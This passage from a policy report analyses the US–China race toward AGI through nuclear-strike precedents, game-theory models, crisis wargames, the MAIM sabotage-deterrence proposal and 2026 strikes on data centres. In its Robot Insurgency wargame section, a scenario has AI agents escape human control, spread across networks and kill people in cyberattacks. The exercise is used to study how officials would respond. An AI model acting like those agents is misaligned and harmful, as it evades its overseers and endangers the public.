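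Israel destroyed Syria's reactor in September 2007, before it was operating. Syria did not retaliate, which was easier for its leaders because Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018. Few foreign governments objected. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to stop inspectors from learning more. It never rebuilt the reactor, and it had no bomb when its government fell in 2024.

The attack on Syria is the clearest success, but conditions were unusually good for the attacker. Syria was a weak country that relied on foreign help, and its programme depended on one site that was not yet operating. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 and found that those in peacetime had caused a modest delay. Wartime attacks caused less delay because attackers missed their targets or did not know where to find them. In 1943, for example, Allied bombing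 of a Norwegian plant that supplied heavy water to Germany's nuclear programme set production back by only a few months.

The attacks that delayed nuclear programmes came well before the threat was imminent. But an early attack is the hardest to justify under international law, and the attacker has the least evidence that the danger is real. Waiting can also make an attack unnecessary. INSS points out that a hostile government may fall or agree to give up its programme, as Libya's did.

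### Iran since Stuxnet

Iran was a harder target. Fuhrmann listed six facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy to set Iran's nuclear programme back significantly. Around 2010, the American government thought that bombing them could start a regional war, but it feared that Israel might bomb them anyway. Cyber sabotage was a less violent alternative.

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Specialists widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility. Iran replaced the machines within months, and its stock of enriched uranium continued to grow. Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program range from almost no time to about two years. Iran also improved its cyber forces, and American prosecutors later charged Iranians with attacks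 on banks in the United States.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran produced a more measurable delay. The American government estimated that under the agreement Iran would need a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and from 2021 Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

In March 2025, American intelligence officials told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel's government said Iran could build one within months, and Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before the next planned talks between Washington and Tehran. The United States joined the bombing nine days later. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

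Iran fired missiles at Israel and an American base in Qatar, and kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. The first American estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months, in a leaked intelligence assessment, to about two years, according to the Pentagon. Israel and the United States began a second campaign in 2026, so they evidently did not think the first had removed the danger. Five months into it, experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) said Iran might still have enough uranium, if processed further, for up to ten bombs.

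In October 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said there was no evidence that Iran had repaired the damaged facilities (Free Press Journal, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026). But he was worried about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA had no information on the state of Iran's stockpile and could not carry out its duty to check that Iran was not diverting material to weapons (Associated Press, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026). It also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, or whether the plant held nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026).

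The delay could therefore be long if the uranium is buried and Iran has no working plant, or much shorter if Iran has moved the uranium to a hidden working plant. The attackers destroyed a lot of equipment, but they now know less about what remains. There is little sign of a settlement that would bring inspectors back. In November, President Trump said a nuclear deal was unnecessary, and Iranian officials refused to send enriched uranium abroad, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026).

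### How AI programmes differ

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed them. The finding that retaliation does not deter attackers comes entirely from targets without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann also lists a few cases in which a state considered attacking a nuclear-armed country's facilities. Only one of these led to an attack, in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during a war and missed. The Soviet and Chinese cases are therefore the better guide to a contest between the United States and China, and in both the stronger state let its rival build the bomb.

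A bomb-maker needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes years to produce in specialised plants. A state that loses one of those plants may be unable to replace it quickly. A company, by contrast, can keep copies of a trained AI model in several places and buy new chips if suppliers have them. An attack on a data centre would still slow research by reducing computing power, but a single strike is unlikely to set back an AI programme as much as Israel's strike set back Syria's nuclear programme.

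Nuclear plants are also easier to recognise than AI projects. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe write that nuclear technology has visible infrastructure and relatively few uses, while the civilian and military forms of AI are often identical. Even so, intelligence on nuclear programmes was often poor. American aircraft did not bomb some Iraqi nuclear facilities in 1991 because nobody in Washington knew about them.

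A nuclear test shows unmistakably that a country has the bomb, and an attacker can also watch for earlier milestones, such as loading fuel into a reactor. Governments have not agreed on equivalent signs for AI. The difference is one of degree, because nuclear technology also has civilian uses, which can make a program's purpose unclear. India made its first nuclear explosive with plutonium from a civilian research reactor, and outsiders argued for years about whether Iran wanted a bomb. But inspectors, when they had access, could measure how much uranium Iran had and how highly it was enriched.

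Finally, governments ran all these nuclear programmes, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. Mueller points out that the US government has only limited influence over its AI companies, which may resist costly protective measures if they don't see the need for them. The companies also have strong reasons to exaggerate what AGI will do, because this attracts investment, so a foreign government may hear inflated claims about an American breakthrough. States seeking the bomb more often hid their progress, and Israel worried that it knew too little about Iraq's.

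Private companies also sell access to their AI or release models for download, so many of a leader's rivals can use its AI, whereas no country could rent an American atomic bomb. A state that is behind may benefit from the leader's progress while it decides what to do, and it would lose that benefit by attacking. If the leader restricted access, that state would have less to lose from an attack.

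## What have formal models and crisis exercises found?

No nuclear power has yet seen another come close to AGI, so researchers rely on models and exercises. Some use game theory, specifying what each country could do and what it would gain or lose, then working out which choices are stable. Others give officials and analysts a fictional crisis and record what they recommend.

### Two countries choose a pace

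*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game between two countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. One country will reach AGI first and receive A, and the other will receive B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers harm from loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

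A country that accelerates while its rival holds back therefore improves its expected payoff, before counting the shared cost, by

R = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If R is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate although both would do better if neither did. If c is larger than R, it is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, meaning that neither country could do better by changing only its own choice. Either both stay at the baseline pace or both accelerate.

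Abraham and colleagues use only symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, then R is 2.4. The table gives the expected payoffs for a small and a large shared cost, with Country 1's payoff first.

| Country 1 | Country 2 | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 2.6, 7.4 | −0.4, 4.4 |
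| Accelerated | Baseline | 7.4, 2.6 | 4.4, −0.4 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |

When c is 1, Country 1 does better by accelerating whether Country 2 holds back (7.4 instead of 6) or accelerates (5 instead of 2.6). The same is true for Country 2, so both accelerate and get 5, when they could have had 6 by both holding back. When c is 4, accelerating alone gives only 4.4, so a country that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating, because it gets 2 instead of −0.4.

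The payoffs also determine how much trust a mutual pause needs. A country should stay at the baseline pace only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than R/c. That threshold is 60 percent when c is 4 and 20 percent when c is 12, but when c is 1 no amount of trust is enough. Inspections that raised a government's confidence in its rival from 50 to 70 percent would therefore change its decision only when c is 4. Abraham and colleagues recommend ways for each side to show that it is keeping to an agreement, but these would sway only a government that already fears the race more than it wants to win it.

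A smaller prize for coming first would also help. If the country that came second received 7 instead of 2, R would fall to 0.9, and even a shared cost of 1 would be enough to turn the dilemma into a coordination game. The leader could promise the laggard such a share, but a rising state has trouble making such promises believable. B might also be high without any promise, because latecomers can learn from the first country's work. If B were larger than A, accelerating would have no appeal. A Chinese government content to let the Americans go first would be in roughly this position.

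### Why a worse disaster may not slow the race

In the table, a country that expects its rival to accelerate gains 2.4 by doing the same, whether c is 1 or 4. A worse possible disaster therefore gives it no extra reason to slow down, because it would bear the shared loss either way.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result. In its model of an AGI race, a country's threshold for going ahead is the same however severe the expected catastrophe. Waiting doesn't reduce the chance of catastrophe, because the rival continues, and the country that comes second is completely dominated and unable to retaliate. The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that waits survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason not to strike first.

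This result follows from two assumptions, both doubtful for the United States and China. If Fearon is right, each could probably still retaliate with nuclear weapons after the other had AGI. A pause by one might also persuade the other to pause, particularly if the other had been racing mainly out of fear. The result fits best where a government has decided that its rival will never stop, and warnings about the danger of AI are unlikely to change such a government's mind.

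### When AGI is close

Countries do not really choose a pace once. Abraham and colleagues also model a longer contest in which AGI might arrive in any round, and each country earns something from ordinary AI in the meantime. In the simpler version, each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. A mutual pause is stable if

((1 − p)/p)(R − c) < C − F

where p is the chance that AGI does *not* arrive in a given round, C is what each country earns per round when both hold back, and F is what a country earns by accelerating alone.

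A nearer AGI makes a pause harder to sustain if the prize is larger than the danger, and easier if the danger is larger. With R kept at 2.4 and each round lasting a year, consider first the case where c is 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, the pause holds only if holding back earns a country about 0.16 a year more than racing alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, holding back must earn 1.4 more. When c is 4, the pause can survive even if racing alone earns more, by up to about 0.18 a year at 10 percent and 1.6 at 50 percent, because a nearer disaster outweighs more income. Two governments could therefore respond differently to the same forecast. The one more afraid of losing would speed up, while the one more afraid of an accident would look for a deal.

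In another version, countries can respond to each other. Each holds back until its rival accelerates, and then both race permanently. Suppose that c is 1, and that each country earns 1 a year while both hold back, 0.5 while both race and 1.5 for a year of racing alone. If AGI is on average ten years away, holding back is worth 15 and breaking the pause about 10.6, so the threat of a permanent race deters both countries from accelerating. If AGI is on average two years away, holding back is worth 7 and breaking the pause 7.2. The pause then fails because the expected losses from the race that follows are too small to outweigh the gain from racing alone.

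It would also fail if a country could cheat for a year without its rival noticing, for example by moving staff from safety work to speeding up training.

### Sabotage, wonder weapons and first strikes

In these games, a country can only speed up or slow down, not attack its rival, so the games are of limited use in predicting when a country that is behind might use force. Root's paper models the race as a series of games between the United States and China in which each country can harm the other.

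In Root's first game, the two countries choose once, and the economy grows fastest if both cooperate, yet the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. This requires each country to gain from sabotage whatever the other does, so the payoffs presumably reward being ahead as well as being rich. Root's players carry out their sabotage, whereas in the deterrence regime called MAIM the threat is supposed to be enough.

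Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and competition intensifies. For example, using the earlier numbers, if the first country to reach AGI also gained a weapon that let it dictate terms, A might rise from 10 to 18 and B fall from 2 to 1. R would then be 5.1, and a shared cost of 4 would no longer be enough to make a pause possible. Both governments only have to expect such a weapon for this to happen, even if it never exists.

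Repetition makes things worse in Root's analysis too. Expecting to meet again can help countries cooperate, but only under certain conditions. Abraham and colleagues note that if the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both sides know how many rounds remain, they will defect in every one. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither can be rewarded for cooperating in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Repetition can also hurt if an advantage won in one round carries over into the next, because the benefits of early sabotage then last longer. Something like this is plausible for AI, where better models help to build their successors.

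When preemptive strikes are possible, countries also fear waiting too long. Suppose peace is worth 5 to a country, striking first is worth 3 and being struck first is worth nothing. The country prefers peace, but it should strike if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that its rival is about to. The rival may be making the same calculation, and each may mistake the other's precautions for preparations to strike.

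Cooperation becomes possible in Root's series of games only when he adds risks that build up, such as misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and proliferation (the spread of the technology). Suppose that each year of racing adds 1 to the shared cost, while R stays at 2.4. The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma for two years, and in the third they have a reason to coordinate. Root thinks they could then cooperate on nonproliferation. By then, however, they would have spent two years racing and perhaps sabotaging each other, which would make it hard to build the trust that coordination requires. They would also have to recognize the accumulated danger, and a government that has raced for two years without an accident may conclude that the warnings were exaggerated.

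### When one country is ahead

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries are equal, so neither is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* instead models a leader and a laggard, each of which can pause or race to build superintelligence. The paper sets the value of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm from losing control of the system on the same scale, so a harm of 3 is three times as bad as winning safely is good. That harm can exceed anything a country might lose to its rival. The result also depends on the size of the lead, how much of the benefit goes to the winner, and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence.

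| Name in the paper | Leader | Laggard | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both think disaster would be far worse than losing |
| Trust | Pauses if the laggard does | Pauses if the leader does | Both prefer a joint pause but fear being exploited |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The leader fears disaster; the laggard fears it less and sees a chance to overtake |
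| Preemption | Races | Races | Both fear losing more than disaster, above all when they are almost level |

"Preemption" here means racing to reach AGI first, not a military strike. It is the most likely outcome when the two countries are close in the race, because cutting corners is then most likely to change who wins.

Subversion may be the most awkward of the four for a leading state. The leader slows down because it is comfortably ahead and worried about an accident, and the laggard takes advantage of the pause. The laggard has little reason to attack, since the leader's caution is already narrowing the gap. The leader may then regret pausing, and a government that foresees this could refuse to pause.

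In the model, if both countries know roughly what it takes to build superintelligence, a confident leader races and the laggard becomes desperate. If they are moderately uncertain, neither can be sure of winning a race, so pausing is rational under a wider range of conditions. Pausing is also easier to justify when the loser keeps more of the benefit.

All this assumes that a country that races faces a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and one that pauses faces none. The 15 percent comes from surveys of AI researchers. In one group of more than 2,700, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of something comparably bad. Opinions about how dangerous AI is are weak evidence of how much a pause would help, and a pause is unlikely to remove the danger completely. The lead also has no natural unit, so there is no way to tell whether an American lead of four to seven months corresponds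 to Preemption or to Subversion.

The paper argues that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would favour a pause, and cites open letters and opinion polls as evidence. In one poll, 64 percent of Americans thought that developers should not build superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. But the model depends on what leaders in Washington and Beijing fear, and a poll of Americans is weak evidence about the leaders in Beijing.

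### American officials face a Chinese moonshot

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are two-hour role-plays for 10 to 16 participants, who need no preparation. Participants usually play senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future and unfolds in two turns. After each turn, the group agrees on advice for the president.

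Predd and colleagues ran one scenario, Two Moonshots, six times. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has already crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Participants first questioned the American company's claim and the timetable for the Chinese programme. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Their most common proposals were for domestic US measures. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and suggested giving AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

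Participants disagreed about how to respond to China. Some thought the danger of falling behind mattered more than any threat to humanity and recommended slowing China down or speeding up American work. Others were more worried about safety and would have given up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing. How seriously participants considered measures that could destabilise relations between the two countries depended on what they expected the first AGI to bring.

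This is the disagreement about R and c that decides the outcome in Abraham and colleagues' model. The overlap is some evidence that the model focuses on what people argue about when they have to give advice, but the evidence is weaker because the same RAND centre produced both the model and the exercises.

The preference for action at home is easier to over-interpret. Participants in these exercises discuss courses of action that a fictional staff presents to them, so their choices depend partly on which options the designers included. The scenario also changes between turns. Participants first fear that China will win, but a turn later an American company may have won already. A group that saw China pull ahead in both turns might have been more willing to consider force. Nobody played the Chinese government, which would have had to react to American acceleration.

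### An attack that nobody can trace

Another scenario in the series, Robot Insurgency, shows how officials might respond to a disaster that could be either sabotage or an accident, although it is not about a race. A cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. In the first turn, nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the attackers turn out to be AI agents that have escaped human control and are spreading through networks worldwide.

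*Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seven were current or former senior officials ("principals") and ten were current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, almost half of them junior.

Participants favoured different responses depending on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they regarded it as an act of war that called for an assertive response, including steps to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They recognised that the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its close cooperation. Fear of further attacks made participants favour more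 aggressive measures and more preventive action, even if it was disruptive.

Participants also looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications. In a real crisis, these measures could give a government more time to investigate.

The same problem could arise between the leading state and a state that is behind. In these exercises, uncertainty and fear of another attack together pushed people towards harsher action. A saboteur who expects confusion to produce restraint might therefore face a harsher response instead. A leading state whose own AI had malfunctioned might also threaten the country whose help it needed most.

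### Games with a Chinese team

In Intelligence Rising, a game that a group of academics has been developing since 2019, participants play both sides of the rivalry. Using cards and dice, they act as government leaders and technology executives, usually including those of the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Google and Tencent. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), six years of these simulations support the view that runaway competition will lead developers to adopt unsafe technology.

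TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game set in 2026 and played in Paris by 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China to hold back Chinese AI. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the two powers were soon close to war.

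The American team chose economic pressure early, before the other side had achieved anything dramatic, which is some evidence of how people behave when told they are in a race. We can learn much less from the link between chip restrictions and Taiwan, because the moderator supplied it. In reality, the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022 without provoking an invasion, although it has never blocked all of them.

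In a smaller session with five players, the American team led an effort to reach an international agreement to stop advanced AI, while the person playing China invested heavily in secret from the first round and built a powerful advantage in cyber operations. This was the Subversion outcome on a small scale, though here the leader also could not see what was happening. But the person playing China had played before, and that experience may explain the result as much as China's strategic position does.

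Intelligence Rising is partly educational. Its designers want players to explore possible futures and become more aware of catastrophic risks from AI, and a session that ended in stability would do little to raise that awareness. Other exercises build their results into the setup more openly. In one version of a tabletop game from the AI Futures Project, the American executive branch is much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the designers expect, and it leads an international agreement to pause. Another version makes China the more worried and competent government instead. These are reasonable ways to explore what a capable government could achieve, but they cannot show how likely any government is to try.

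### How many games would be enough?

Girven, a RAND researcher, reported 52 runs of nine Day After scenarios in the first year or so, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play, or about 13 people in each two-hour session. RAND later ran a single scenario about an AI-generated virus ten times, with 119 participants. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations in total. Girven describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction.

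Players in a group influence one another, so a session with 13 players is closer to one observation than to 13. The designers also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs as they learned from earlier groups, which improved the discussion but made the runs harder to compare.

In September 2026, War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, published a proposal for more analytic wargames, in which designers control the variables, test a particular hypothesis and run the game often enough to judge whether a difference is due to chance. To study how a laggard would respond, researchers could tell half the groups that the leader's advantage will last three months and the other half that it will last ten years, and keep everything else the same. If 20 percent of groups recommended an attack in one condition and 50 percent in the other, the researchers would need nearly 40 groups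 in each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. RAND has run enough sessions for an experiment of that size, but it has spread them over many scenarios.

Even such an experiment would measure only what this sort of participant advises when no lives are at stake. War on the Rocks treats the information from wargames as human data, shaped by the players' professional beliefs and tolerance for risk, and finds much of its value in how and why they decide. An American official who recommends an assertive response to China in a two-hour exercise does not have to live with the consequences. A president would, and might therefore be more cautious, or less cautious if he thought voters would not forgive him for losing the race. American analysts' choices are an even poorer guide to what the leadership in Beijing would do, and that leadership may well be the one deciding whether to accept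 second place.

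## Could sabotage, or the threat of it, hold back the leader?

A state that is losing the race but does not want a war could threaten to damage the leader's AI programme if the leader comes too close to superintelligence. If the leader believed the threat and held back, the rival would not have to carry it out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed this idea under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike.

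The strategy combines a prediction that states will sabotage threatening AI projects with advice on how to make such sabotage less dangerous. A government could believe the prediction and still reject the advice.

### What states would do anyway

Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to become normal even if nobody designs a system around it. Rivals may fear both domination by the leader and an accident with its AI, and sabotage delays the dangerous AI whichever fear is right.

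Governments could also begin without a dramatic change of policy. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that intelligence services already spy on rivals' technology and military cyber units already prepare to disrupt it, because that is their job even when little is at stake.

A rival would start with espionage to find out how close the leader was. It could then interfere covertly with the leader's work, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally strike data centres or their power supply. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, gives a longer list in order of severity: cyberattacks, deniable physical sabotage, assassinations, conventional missile strikes and nuclear attacks. Delaney thinks the likelihood falls steeply along the list, partly because the United States might be unable to tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a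 conventional or nuclear warhead.

### Advice on keeping it limited

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes measures meant to keep sabotage between states from escalating to more severe attacks. States would make clear in advance which activities they would disrupt and how they would escalate, and would keep discussing where the limits lay. They would build data centres in remote places so that an attack would kill few people. They would also learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot. Over time, inspections and checks on chip locations could replace some of the spying.

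Hendrycks and Khoja give the surprising advice that states should remain vulnerable. They want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Delaney writes that a supporter of MAIM might therefore want American companies to stop short of the strictest cybersecurity, so that China could see what they were doing and, if necessary, stop it without missiles. But a foreign intelligence service that can see into a laboratory can often copy its work too, and so can less cautious intruders. Burdette and Demelash, by contrast, recommended hardening and dispersing data centres to make an attack pointless.

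Analysts also disagree about who would be the aggressor. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), objects that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is coercive, and that threatening to stop one is self-defence. Their reply is reasonable if the leader is making such a bid, but much weaker if the leader is a company training a better model to sell, which is what most frontier development looks like from inside the United States.

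### The contrast with nuclear deterrence

A nuclear power deters attack by being able to retaliate afterwards, whereas under MAIM a state acts before it has suffered any harm, because it expects its rival to become too strong.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards superintelligence |
| What the offender loses | Its cities | Its AI programme, or some months of work |
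| What happens if the other side waits | It can still retaliate | It may lose the chance to act |
| Must it know who attacked? | Yes | No, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |

Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this but think critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. They call it preemption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By Mueller's definitions it would be prevention, since the rival is not about to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect less of MAIM than nuclear deterrence has delivered. In their view, it only has to discourage the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify.

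The comparison with Iran does little to support the case for sabotage, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and the bombing left inspectors knowing less about its uranium.

### Can a rival see what is happening?

A state can't stop a breakthrough that it doesn't notice. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM relies too heavily on watching computing power, chips and data centres. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much and are far harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than its American counterparts. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

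Progress might also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to report it, or at any one of many sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models. Watching them all takes a lot of spying, and a government that catches a spy in a laboratory can't easily tell whether the spy came to monitor the work or steal it. A worried government might also feed its rival false information to make its own programme look less advanced.

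The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a dash to superintelligence, or it might miss a real dash. Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms if real dashes are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival attempts a dash in one year out of 20, and that intelligence agencies detect nine out of ten attempts but raise a false alarm in one out of ten years without an attempt. Over 200 years, they would catch nine of the ten attempts and raise 19 false alarms, so only about a third of their alarms would be real.

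Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposed inspections would improve visibility. They are right that MAIM did not create the problem. But a state that has promised to act on what it sees will suffer more from its mistakes than one that plans to withstand a shock and recover, as Frelinger and Mueller recommend.

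Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier for spies to penetrate than Chinese ones, which have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic surveillance. China, which is behind and so has more reason to use sabotage, therefore has the better view of its rival's progress. That makes observability a smaller problem for MAIM today than it would be if China took the lead.

### Where would the red line be?

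Deterrence usually works better when the other side knows what it must not do. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a limit. They prefer to draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human researchers.

That line may be hard to find in practice. Delaney notes that the leader could add computing power and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step gave China a reason to intervene. OpenAI's rising success rates for 2026, for example, don't show when assistance becomes autonomy. A rival that waited for agents to succeed at every task would probably wait too long.

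David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, raises a different objection, that rivals would have no time to respond after the leader crossed the red line if a recursion produced superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have this taking months to years. If those projections are wrong, inspections could still support an earlier red line with a wider margin of safety.

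They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No rival has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft, which keep some distance from NATO territory although nobody has told Russia exactly what would get one shot down.

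These examples are less reassuring than they look, because each involves discouraging an unusual act. Russia complies simply by not attacking the grid, whereas a leader in AI would have to give up profitable work already under way. A vague threat would leave it unsure how much to give up, and its companies would probably interpret the threat in their own favour. Ambiguity could still make the leader more cautious, but it is poorly suited to stopping research at a particular point.

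### Can anyone disable a frontier AI programme?

Mueller doubts that a few strikes could cripple the American programme, and Delaney adds that companies might move their work to protected underground sites or spread training over many locations. Hendrycks and Khoja think this underestimates how vulnerable the industry is. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that companies can't easily bury them. Most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Companies could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would use time and money they could otherwise spend on developing artificial general intelligence.

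The size of the delay depends on how much computing an attack destroys and how quickly the victim replaces it. If a leader's computing power normally doubles every T months, destroying a fraction f of it sets the leader back by

T × log₂(1/(1 − f))

If the leader has 20 equally large sites and doubles its computing power every 12 months, losing three sites would delay it by just under three months. To cause a six-month delay, an attacker would have to destroy about 29 percent of the leader's computing power, or six sites. If doubling took two years, destroying three sites would cause almost as long a delay, so an attack sets the victim back further when it cannot get new chips. The formula assumes that research depends only on computing power and that the leader keeps building at the same rate, though a frightened government might well build faster.

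Covert interference could be more efficient than destruction. If a rival tampered with the leader's models, or merely claimed that it had, the leader might not be able to trust them for military work. Delaney thinks this could make a decisive advantage harder to achieve even if the data centres survived.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

There is now some evidence about physical attacks. Before dawn on 1 March 2026, early in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone damaged a third, in Bahrain, when it came down nearby. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that Amazon confirmed the damage. The sites had guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, but no protection against missiles. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think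 tank RUSI, nobody had used physical force against public cloud infrastructure before, which would rule out the 12-day war of 2025 as an earlier test.

Data centres in Iran also came under attack. On 11 March a strike hit one in Tehran belonging to Bank Sepah, a state-run bank that pays much of Iran's military, The Jerusalem Post reported. On 6 April a US-Israeli airstrike destroyed servers and decades of research data at Sharif University of Technology's computing centre, according to the university's president. The centre supported Iran's AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). The Sharif strike is the closest case to an attack on a national AI programme. But Israel had said it was targeting alleged military infrastructure at universities, and Iran was nowhere near reaching AGI first.

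The Gulf strikes did lasting damage to the sites, but an attacker could not have known how much from the first reports. Amazon initially described progress with repairs in the UAE but warned customers that recovery would take a long time (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Six months later, its Bahrain operation was still effectively offline, and it had given up on recovering data held only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

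The strikes did much less harm to Amazon as a whole. Most affected customers moved their work to other regions, and the disruption stayed local. The company still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. A leading AI developer could also move a consumer service to other regions, but it might struggle to move a large training run, which needs a great many chips at once when spare capacity is scarce. The strikes therefore support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that individual sites are fragile, but also Mueller's claim that the system as a whole is resilient.

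They also show how little an attacker may know about its target. RUSI thinks Iran chose the Amazon sites deliberately, perhaps to frighten investors away from the Gulf, disrupt daily life or interfere with military computing. But Iran was very unlikely to know whether American or Israeli forces used those buildings, because cloud companies don't publish lists of their clients and can move work between sites. This uncertainty also makes it harder to judge whether a strike is legal, since an attacker may strike a site with both civilian and military uses only if the military benefit outweighs the civilian harm. An attacker trying to stop a particular AI project would have the same difficulty finding the right building.

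The fighting spread beyond digital targets. After the bank strike, Iran threatened economic centres and banks linked to the United States and Israel, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Iran threatens Nvidia, Microsoft, other tech companies with strikes*. By the end of March it had named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American technology companies as targets, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed another Amazon facility in Bahrain in retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant. Amazon's public status page did not confirm this, as w.media noted in *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

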